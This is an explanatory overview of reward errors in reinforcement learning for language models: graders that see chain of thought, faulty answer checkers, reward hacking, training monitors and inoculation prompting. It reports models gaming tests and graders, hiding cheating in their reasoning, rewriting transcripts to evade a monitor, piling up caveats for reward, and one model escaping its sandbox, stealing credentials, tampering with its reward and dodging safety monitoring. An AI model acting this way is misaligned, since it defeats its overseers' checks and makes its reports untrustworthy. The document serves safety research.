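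This conclusion rests partly on trust in OpenAI. Its staff told Redwood that the power-seeking example was unlikely but couldn't share the reason, and they treat the size of the RL run as a commercial secret. Redwood considers the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects that OpenAI publishes only favourable evidence. However, Redwood got OpenAI to add answers to its most important questions before publication.

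### Reading what the grader reads

The simplest check is to pick episodes at random and read the exact text that reached the grader. If a fault affects a share $p$ of episodes, the probability that $n$ independent samples include at least one affected episode is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Fault | Share of episodes | Chance with 100 samples | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
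| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | About 200 |
| Opus 4.6, smaller error | 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

If a small share $p$ of transcripts is exposed, a reviewer must read roughly $3/p$ transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding an exposed one. Anthropic put the smaller error at below 0.01%, so a reviewer would need to read at least 30,000 transcripts. Redwood Research proposed reading 100 samples and noted that the reader must know the chain of thought isn't supposed to be there. Someone who only checks whether the grades are fair could read an exposed transcript without noticing anything wrong.

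Sampling within each type of environment is far more efficient than sampling the whole run. Anthropic's smaller error affected only one type of request, so if every episode of that type was exposed, a single sample from it would have been enough to find the error. Redwood also suggests focusing some checks on influential parts of training, such as the final stage, where many of those episodes occurred.

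A program could do most of the checking for leaked reasoning by adding a random string to the reasoning in a test episode and searching the grader's input for it. This makes it practical to test every environment before training. Anthropic already screens environments for exploitable rewards, but doesn't say whether that screening covers what graders can see.

### Changing only the reasoning

The second check, also from Redwood, is to change only the reasoning in a finished rollout and grade it again. If the grader has no access to the reasoning, the edit can't affect its score. If the score changes by more than it does when the grader scores the same text twice, the reasoning is affecting the reward.

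This test can distinguish harmless exposure from harmful exposure. The spreadsheet script would fail the reading test because the reasoning is in its input, but changing the reasoning would not change the score it gives. A grader that reacts only to admissions of cheating might not respond to a neutral paraphrase, so the test should also insert sentences such as "Let's hack" or remove them where they occur. Randomly chosen rollouts may contain too few admissions to show the effect.

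Randomness in a grader's scores can hide a small effect of seeing the model's reasoning. Redwood's review of OpenAI's analysis considers a grader whose score shifts by one point out of ten in 1% of cases when it sees the reasoning. If all the shifts go in the same direction, the average shift is 0.01 points. If repeated scores of the same text have a standard deviation of one point, developers would need about 80,000 scores with the reasoning and 80,000 without it before that average shift reached twice its standard error. If the grader always gives the same score to the same text, any difference within a pair proves that the reasoning affected the score, and about 300 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing one.

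Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a process to catch most environments with this fault before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. Redwood also suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that many teams at Anthropic build environments in parallel and nobody is responsible for checking what all the graders receive.

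## Automatic checkers that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

A grader can misjudge an answer even when it receives the correct text. For maths and programming, developers mostly use verifiers, which are cheap to run and hard to influence with flattery. But they reject many right answers and accept some wrong ones, and the damage depends on which answers they misjudge.

### Comparing a mathematical answer with the key

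An answer-matcher finds the final answer in a response, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with the answer key. The simplest matchers compare characters. Better ones parse the formula, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. Even these can fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular matchers on answers to questions from four maths training sets, using GPT-4o to judge which answers were right. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were right. But they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and as few as 78% on the hardest set. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

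In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 responses that a matcher called Prime Verifier had marked wrong and asked two language models to judge them again. Both models judged 38.5% of the responses right, and people who checked 200 of these disagreed with the models about only one. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

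A checker's accuracy depends on its settings as well as its software. *Checking the Checkers* reports that four configurations of widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more, which is what a tolerance of 0.01% would allow.

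The answer key may be wrong or incomplete. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing a key can change the expression in it. For *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them.

### Tests that are too narrow or too loose

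SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bug fixes from open-source Python projects. Each task has some tests that fail until the bug is fixed and others that check whether the rest of the program still works. The model receives the bug report but not the tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having experts screen 1,699 older tasks for faults, and it became a standard measure of programming ability.

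In February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

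- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. One task asks for support for Python type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. A working fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
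- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty tests are one reason o3 would fail a task, but it does mean that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. Narrow tests also favour models that have seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention.

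An audit of tasks that a model fails will mostly miss tests that are too loose, since models pass those. Someone has to submit wrong code to find them. *Checking the Checkers* describes an automated attacker that found a wrong fix passing the tests in 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. Writing more tests doesn't always help. When language models wrote repair tests, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

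Loose tests can also mislead research on cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes programming problems that each had a deliberately exploitable verifier and a secure one. The researchers looked for cheating by comparing the two rewards, but many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker tests had missed.

### Language models as verifiers

A model-based verifier is a language model that judges whether a response matches the answer key. It can recognise that 180 minutes equals 3 hours, but it may also accept a wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* reports one comparison on a set of competition problems in which a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

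Automatic checkers sometimes accept responses that barely count as answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier, which raised the share of right answers it recognised from 49% to 62% and made the answers it accepted more likely to be right. They also paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of worthless response, including a lone bracket, gibberish, and confident statements such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct". But the verifier accepted responses with confident openings of this kind 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before the fine-tuning.

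Larger models were only partly protected. One kind of bogus explanation fooled a maths-specialised model with 72 billion parameters 37.8% of the time. The most robust verifier, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first, so a misleading answer has no intermediate text to influence.

### What the errors do to learning

Suppose a checker accepts a share $t$ of the policy's right answers and a share $f$ of its wrong ones. If acceptance gives a reward of 1 and rejection gives 0, the average reward is $t$ for right answers and $f$ for wrong ones, a gap of $t-f$.

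GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which for a large group is close to $q = pt + (1-p)f$. The two kinds of answer are then left with

$$t-q=(1-p)(t-f) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f-q=-p(t-f).$$

Training makes right answers more likely when $t-f$ is positive and wrong answers more likely when it is negative. When it is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness and the policy drifts. *Rate or Fate?* derives this result and calls $t-f$ by its name in statistics, Youden's index. In the paper's experiments on Python tasks, accuracy rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative.

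Take 1,000 answers of which 100 are right, with $t=0.62$ and $f=0.05$. The checker accepts 62 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so 42% of the rewarded answers are wrong. Training still moves in the right direction, because a right answer is about 12 times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one. The table keeps 10% of answers right and varies the checker. Its fourth column divides the gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, as GRPO does:

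| $t$ | $f$ | Gap | Gap in GRPO's advantages | Rewarded answers that are wrong | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 0% | Improves |
| 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 1.84 | 42% | Improves more slowly |
| 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 81% | Improves much more slowly |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90% | Drifts |
| 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.18 | −0.44 | 92% | Gets worse |

Unlike these rates, the 38.5% that Xu and colleagues measured is the share of rejections that were mistakes, so it doesn't determine $t$. In the worked example, the checker rejects 38% of right answers, but only 4% of its rejections (38 of 893) are mistakes.

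A narrower gap also makes chance matter more, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed to tell right answers from wrong ones equally reliably. Rejections can remove the signal altogether, because GRPO can't learn from a group in which every answer scores 0. In Xu and colleagues' early training runs, the matcher found no right answer for 50% of prompts, although only 35% had none.

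*Rate or Fate?* predicts that if the gap is positive, its size affects only how fast the policy learns, and the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect checker. This prediction assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{(t-f)/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.2 and the policy starts at 10% accuracy, it can reach 94% with a perfect checker but only 66% with a gap of 0.57, however long it trains.

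Two checkers with the same gap can also do different amounts of harm. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment with a gap of 0.3 in which the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which may explain part of the difference. When few answers are right, accepting many wrong ones increases the spread and so shrinks the advantages.

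### Why errors tied to a kind of answer are worse

The calculation so far treats $t$ and $f$ as fixed, which is reasonable for random errors. But suppose the 45 wrong answers in the example share a feature that the checker always accepts, like the median functions that mishandled lists of even length. Those 45 answers score 1 every time, while right answers score 0.62 on average.

In a simple model, each kind of answer becomes more common at a rate set by how far its reward exceeds the average. Right answers grow from 10% to about 27% of all answers at first, because most wrong answers still earn nothing. But the favoured wrong answers grow faster, which raises $f$. Once $f$ passes 0.62, the gap is negative and accuracy falls towards zero. The average reward rises throughout. If the errors were random, accuracy would approach 100%.

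Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so the team could add one error at a time and still measure true accuracy:

| Error added to the checker | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | Slower learning; the model stopped using the marker |
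| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stalled; by step 50 the checker accepted nearly everything |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalled |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapsed |

*Checking the Checkers* gives the final accuracies as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. The two results differ because the model behaved differently when using each word. A model can write "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly, but once it does this every time, all its answers earn the same reward and it stops learning. To use "python", the model wrote a program that it couldn't run and made up the output.

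Systematic rejections of right answers were usually less harmful, because the model could change its style and keep the correct content. When the checker rejected right answers in English, for example, the model began answering in Chinese.

Lenient tests don't always make training collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models with ordinary programming tests that were too lenient, and wrong solutions did not become more common. Nearly half of the undeserved reward still went to solutions with real bugs, concentrated in tasks that an audit could have identified beforehand. The next section covers policies that find the gaps in lenient tests.

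### Why studies disagree about noise

Some researchers conclude from their experiments that RL copes well with faulty rewards, and others that even a little noise does harm. The experiments differ in the model, the kind of noise and the quality of the "clean" data. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested different models and subjects, replacing answer keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive* also used a model's wrong answers, and studied the human errors in BIRD.

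| Noise | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of maths questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without noise | *Checking the Checkers* |
| Rewards reversed on 30% of maths questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse | *Checking the Checkers* |
| Frequent wrong answers as keys, up to 70% | Qwen, on maths and science | Tolerated | *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* |
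| Frequent wrong answers as keys, 50% | Llama; Qwen on graph problems | Decline | *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* |
| A model's wrong answers as keys, 50% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | More than 3 points lower on MATH-500 | *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* |
| Human errors in 62% of database questions | Five models | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower | *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* |

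Part of the disagreement is over how to describe similar results. Reversing 40% of rewards lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 3.8 points. One paper describes this as robustness, while Zhu and Kang call a similar loss destructive. Comparing a model with its untrained version also makes noise look milder. Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.8%, and some of its improvement probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form.

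The kind of noise matters because it changes the gap between how often the checker accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If the checker reverses its verdicts on 40% of questions, the gap is −1 on those questions and +1 on the rest, which averages 0.2. A wrong answer key instead rejects every right answer and always accepts one particular wrong one. If the model already makes that mistake often, it can easily earn reward. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned 149% more reward when all the keys were wrong than when they were clean, so a higher reward curve did not indicate better data.

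Zhu and Kang rechecked a set of supposedly all-wrong answer keys with GPT-5 Pro, another language model, a matcher and some manual review, and found that at least 16% of the answers were correct. Earlier researchers had reported that training on these keys came within 5 points of training on correct ones. With the correct answers removed, a model trained on the wrong keys scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, about the same as a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. A later section covers gains from wholly random rewards.

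The BIRD result is the best evidence about real mistakes, since the errors weren't artificial and the test set also had corrected answer keys. But it comes from only 600 questions in one field, repeated ten times for each model. The type of noise is less able to explain the contrast between Qwen and Llama. On maths, Llama's training reward hardly changed as more keys became wrong, which suggests it was learning to reproduce the wrong answers.

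### Corrections, and what each must know

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two formulas for random errors. The backward correction needs both rates and replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-f}{t-f}.$$

On average this gives right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, as a perfect checker would. With $t=0.62$ and $f=0.05$, an accepted answer gets 1.67 and a rejected one −0.09. If $t-f$ were only 0.1, the formula would multiply the difference between acceptance and rejection by ten, which would also magnify chance errors and mistakes in the estimated rates.

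The forward correction needs only $t$. It weights accepted answers by $1-t$ and rejected answers by $-t$, or +0.38 and −0.62 in the example. The average weight is then zero for right answers and $-(t-f)$ for wrong ones, so the update makes wrong answers less likely and, as a result, right answers more likely.

Neither formula identifies which accepted answers are wrong. The forward weight is $r-t$, the original reward minus a constant, and the backward correction shifts and rescales the reward. When errors are random, the original reward already pushes training in the right direction on average, so the benefit has to come from better scaling and a different baseline. GRPO would undo both changes by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected numbers in place of GRPO's advantages.

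A small Qwen model averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training. Training it with an artificial checker whose rejections depended on an answer's format lowered the average to 17.6%. With the backward correction, the trained model averaged 31.2%, and with the forward correction, 31.9%. When the checker was a real matcher, the forward correction improved four models by only 1.4 to 2.4 points over training on the matcher's uncorrected verdicts.

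In practice the forward correction also requires some knowledge of $f$. To estimate $t$, the team uses a small language model to check a sample of rejected answers and counts how many it marks as right, but assumes that every answer the matcher accepted was right. In the worked example, this would count 107 correct acceptances instead of 62 and put $t$ at 0.74. That error only changes the constant, which may be why wrong estimates did little harm in the team's tests. Wrong keys are a bigger problem. Even when Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates, it did no better than ordinary GRPO, because the errors depended on the question.

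A second verifier can reduce these errors. Xu and colleagues' TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks only the answers that the matcher rejects. Training with it raised average scores on four benchmarks by 2.6 to 2.8 points, although the team had chosen training questions prone to false rejections. It added 6% to the training cost. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points with a similar setup. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which compared a matcher with 13 model-based verifiers, found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

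This method doesn't require error rates, but the second verifier must be reliable on the answers it receives. If it accepts 80% of the right answers sent to it and 10% of the wrong ones, $t$ in the example rises to 0.92 and $f$ to 0.15. The gap between them widens from 0.57 to 0.78, but the share of rewarded answers that are wrong also rises, from 42% to 59%. If the newly accepted wrong answers share a feature that the policy can learn, the wider gap may not last.

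Developers can estimate both rates by judging random samples of accepted and rejected answers by hand. In the example, 100 rejected answers would contain only about four right ones, so the sample of rejected answers needs to be larger. The estimates go out of date as the policy changes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that had no answer key and caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

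## What models learn from training environments that can be cheated

The policies in the previous section could only write answers that suited a faulty checker. An agent can do more, because it trains in an *environment*, which is a task together with its tools, files and grader. It may be able to edit the tests, find the answer key or end the program before any check runs. Researchers call earning reward through such a flaw *reward hacking*. Training reinforces the cheat, but it is harder to say what else the model learns. In some experiments it learned little beyond cheating, while in others it became willing to do serious harm for reward, or behaved badly even where there was no reward to gain.

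### How training finds a cheat

Take a programming task whose tests are wrong, so that no honest solution passes. A model writes 16 rollouts. Fifteen are honest and score 0, and one cheats and scores 1. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, the cheat gets an advantage of +3.87 and each honest attempt −0.26. If a share $q$ of the group earns the reward, each of those rollouts gets

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},$$

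so the rarer a successful cheat is, the harder training pushes towards it. It also has plenty of chances to turn up. A cheat that the model tries once in 10,000 rollouts has a 56% chance of appearing in a batch of 8,192, the size of the programming batches in *Rufus-Air*.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. Training normally lasted 24 steps. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating in nearly every rollout by the end, which left no differences in reward to learn from.

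Telling a model not to cheat leaves this incentive in place. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating in four models but didn't prevent it. Under those prohibitions, the models' reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing.

### A model trained on 80 hackable environments

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment meant to approximate a training run without its usual work to prevent and detect cheating. It trained a large, Opus-class model on 80 environments from its own production training that had previously allowed some form of reward hacking, as Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports. The model, which Anthropic called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat at a high rate.

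Anthropic then gave Hacker-Opus simulated tasks in which misbehaviour could earn reward. In security exercises, the model left its sandbox (the isolated space it was supposed to work in), stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. The instructions for one exercise put all outside systems off limits, but the model attacked one even after describing it as real. To satisfy a grader, it gave advice on building biological weapons. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

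One simulation drew on a July 2026 incident described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), poorly isolated OpenAI models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during a security evaluation that included tasks its designers thought might be impossible.

Hacker-Opus's misbehaviour depended heavily on a visible grader. While misbehaving, the model often wrote in its chain of thought that it wanted to satisfy the grader or get a high score. In tests without a clear grader, or where misbehaving couldn't earn a high reward, it appeared aligned. Many ordinary alignment tests have no obvious grader, so it could pass them. Anthropic also looked for self-preservation, research sabotage, and efforts to gain reward beyond the current task, and found no evidence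 of them.

The checkpoint that training started from never launched an unauthorised attack. According to Xataka, Anthropic's production models didn't show these behaviours in the same simulations either. Production models also go through a great deal of RL, so RL in general is less likely to be the cause. But they also differ from Hacker-Opus in their safety training. Anthropic tentatively concludes that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor in recent real incidents.

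### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model can behave well because it shares the developers' aims or because it expects good behaviour to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell these apart. They fine-tune two copies of a model on *synthetic documents*, invented articles and textbooks written as though some claim were true. For one copy, the documents imply that graders reward a certain coding style and that the developers prefer its opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

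$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{style} \mid \text{grader wants it}) - P(\text{style} \mid \text{developers want it}).$$

The gap ranges from −100 percentage points for a model that always follows the developers to 100 for one that always follows the grader. Across checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training, it tended to grow during RL. In a test where finishing the task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor, the late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

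The team applied the measure to two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the gap on one coding style rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after. The change in Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was much smaller, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

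### Why similar experiments gave different results

The Redwood models cheated in new environments but showed almost no other misbehaviour. This is puzzling because a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that models that learned to cheat in production programming environments also cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. That is a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

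*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the 2025 study at the UK government's AI Security Institute, using open models and tools. Cheating was easy to reproduce, but broad misalignment was uneven. Among the runs that were trained on synthetic documents and learned to cheat, the average misalignment score ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of the misalignment came from one test in which the model, working as a trading assistant, could frame a colleague to expand its own role. One model did so in 65% of cases but scored 5.5% or less on each of the other tests.

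| Experiment | Models | How they met the cheats | Misbehaviour beyond cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Prompts or synthetic documents | Broad |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, gpt-oss | Prompts, documents or both | Uneven |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompts or documents | Broad |
| Redwood Research | gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 | Found them during RL | Almost none |
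| Anthropic, 2026 | Opus-class model | 80 hackable production environments | Severe, where it could earn reward |

Telling models about the cheats beforehand may affect what they learn from cheating. A text that groups many tricks under the name "reward hacking" could lead a model to treat them as one trait and connect that trait with stories about dangerous AI. Jose and Stastny showed that documents can steer what a model learns from cheating. They trained Llama on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as favoring consequentialist answers (ones that judge an act by its results) to ethical questions. After learning to cheat, the model gave such answers significantly more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating made a meaningful difference alone. But broad misalignment doesn't require synthetic documents, because hints in the prompt were enough in their main experiment.

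The effect of variety in the cheats is harder to judge. Golechha and colleagues used environments with three cheats, which a model could memorise, and suspected that more variety would produce more misalignment. Redwood's environments were more varied but produced less misalignment. Varied environments may teach separate tricks that become a general search for reward only with longer training or a more capable model.

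Differences between models can't explain everything either. Both of Redwood's models became broadly misaligned after SFT on code with hidden security flaws, so they were capable of broad misalignment. A KL penalty may have affected the British results. In two comparisons, models trained with a higher penalty more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway, and the team saw less misalignment in those runs. Redwood used no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain why it found so little misalignment.

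Redwood's result may differ from Anthropic's 2026 result because of the choice of tests. Redwood's models misbehaved only where they could identify or guess a reward, as did Hacker-Opus. The two experiments may therefore have found the same tendency, with Hacker-Opus doing far more damage because it was more capable and had more to exploit in its tests. Redwood's models often tried one trick in a new environment and then gave up. A shared tendency to pursue visible or guessable rewards doesn't explain the three experiments in which models were told about the cheats beforehand, because those models also misbehaved, to varying degrees, where there was no obvious reward. Training one model on the same environments with and without that information, then testing each version with and without a visible grader, would show whether the information is responsible.

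### Screening environments before training

Released models still cheat, though the best rarely do. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, and models from several other companies at more than 10%. An agent with a low rate can still cheat often if it has many chances to cheat each day.

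The most direct defence is to fix an environment before training a model on it. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview describes a process that checks environments for reward hacks and for conflicts between the prompt's instructions and the behaviour the grader rewards. The process found many faults, which Anthropic fixed. A separate check looked for environments where gaining power or resources would help a model score well, and none rated highly on this measure.

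Anthropic hadn't measured how effective the screening was, and it knew that some faulty environments had reached training. Counting the faults found doesn't show what share was caught, because nobody knows how many remain. Planting known faults in environments before screening would give an estimate. If screening found 40 of 50 planted faults, it would probably find about 80% of similar real ones, though perhaps fewer of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

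Later disclosures suggest the gap was considerable. Xataka reports that in February 2026, Mythos Preview had learned to pile up caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty scored them well. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the environment. By spring, the company was creating environments faster than it could review them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt much of the review process and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so a better detector alone would not have been enough.

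### Testing the training monitor

Monitoring during training can catch problems that screening misses. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers read a selection. The review found rare cases in which the model got around restrictions in its environment to shorten a task. It found no clear deception unrelated to the task and no sign of unexpected long-term goals.

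A monitor may raise few alarms because the model behaves well or because the monitor misses bad behaviour. To find out which, Anthropic tested a key component of its monitoring on realistic examples of known reward hacks and on datasets that earlier research had used to cause emergent misalignment. The component reliably detected all the datasets. It also flagged about 90% of the tested hacks often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as a severe problem if they had appeared in training.

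That figure counts distinct hacks, not individual episodes, so a monitor can miss many instances of a common hack and still reveal that it exists. But a hack can also appear too rarely to produce enough alerts. The figure covers only hacks that Anthropic already knew about.

The misses have more in common than the percentage suggests:

- Some hacks consisted of doing only the part of the task that would be graded, or of picking out tasks that offered easy points.
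- In one, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that another model, acting as the grader, accepted it.
- The monitor classed one attempt to misuse a tool as inefficient work.
- It didn't flag another because the training prompt had described the behaviour as permissible.

Most of these cheats look like ordinary work. Someone reading a transcript sees an agent finish part of a job or give a confident answer, and can recognise the cheat only by knowing what the task required and how the grader scored it. Giving the monitor the grading code and the correct answer might therefore help more than building it on a stronger language model.

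Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reliably detected hacks so that the monitor would be less likely to notice them. With a single attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but no hack dropped below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the tested hacks fell below that threshold.

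Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against this monitor. A model therefore gets no reward for evading it, unlike the penalised model in OpenAI's earlier experiment, which learned to hide its cheating. There is still a weaker form of selection, because if developers repair the environments that set off the monitor, the remaining cheats will tend to be those it can't detect. Anthropic tries to limit this by repairing root causes and not using its monitors to develop fixes.

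### Inoculation prompting

The hack that escaped because a prompt had permitted it points to a conflict between two defences. *Inoculation prompting* adds a line to the training prompt that allows or even requests the unwanted behaviour, and developers leave the line out when they use the model. They want the model to learn to cheat only when told to, rather than in general.

The simplified model used for the goblins shows why this could work. It split a behaviour's log-odds into a part for each prompt and a part shared across prompts. If a model cheats 2% of the time under a neutral prompt, training must raise the log-odds by 8.5 to bring that to 99%. If the prompt asks for cheating and the model already cheats 90% of the time, the log-odds need to rise by only 2.4, which leaves less change to carry over to the shared part.

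In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method with SFT by training a small Qwen model on programming solutions that all passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than before training, presumably because it still learned how to follow instructions and write valid code. Prompts that drew out more bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, as the calculation would predict. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where the team could measure this.

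In RL, inoculation (a prompt telling the model that cheating is acceptable) can stop other misbehaviour from developing alongside the cheating, though the model still cheats. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's 2025 study. Jose and Stastny used a prompt that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." Their inoculated models cheated but scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. A plausible explanation is that models learn in pretraining to associate cheating with bad character, and permission makes cheating weaker evidence of it.

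Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. They tried six prompts on one small Olmo model, and misalignment on two tests was highest with inoculation prompts. The training runs used a KL penalty and produced little misalignment to begin with, so the experiment was less likely to show protection.

Inoculation prompting has a direct drawback, because a model that has permission to cheat tends to start sooner. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated in nearly 100% of training attempts with an inoculation prompt and almost never cheated after the team removed it. The method is meant to produce this difference, but attempts that cheat teach a model little about solving the task honestly. For this reason, Anthropic describes inoculation as a backup to screening and monitoring.

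The prompt's wording also matters. In a test on flattery, one prompt from Wichers and colleagues told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the protection.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, so that it would be safe even when developers didn't control the training prompts. They fine-tuned Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about cheating are therefore poor evidence of what it will learn from cheating.

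The most serious limitation of inoculation is that some prompts can still trigger the bad behaviour after training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that taught it to adopt Hitler's persona when a question used a special format. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler as its name in 31% of its answers to such questions. Inoculation nearly eliminated this in most runs, as long as there was no system prompt. When the inoculation prompt was present, the rate was close to 100%, and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts tend to revive suppressed behaviour more strongly when they produce an internal state more similar to the one the inoculation prompt produces.

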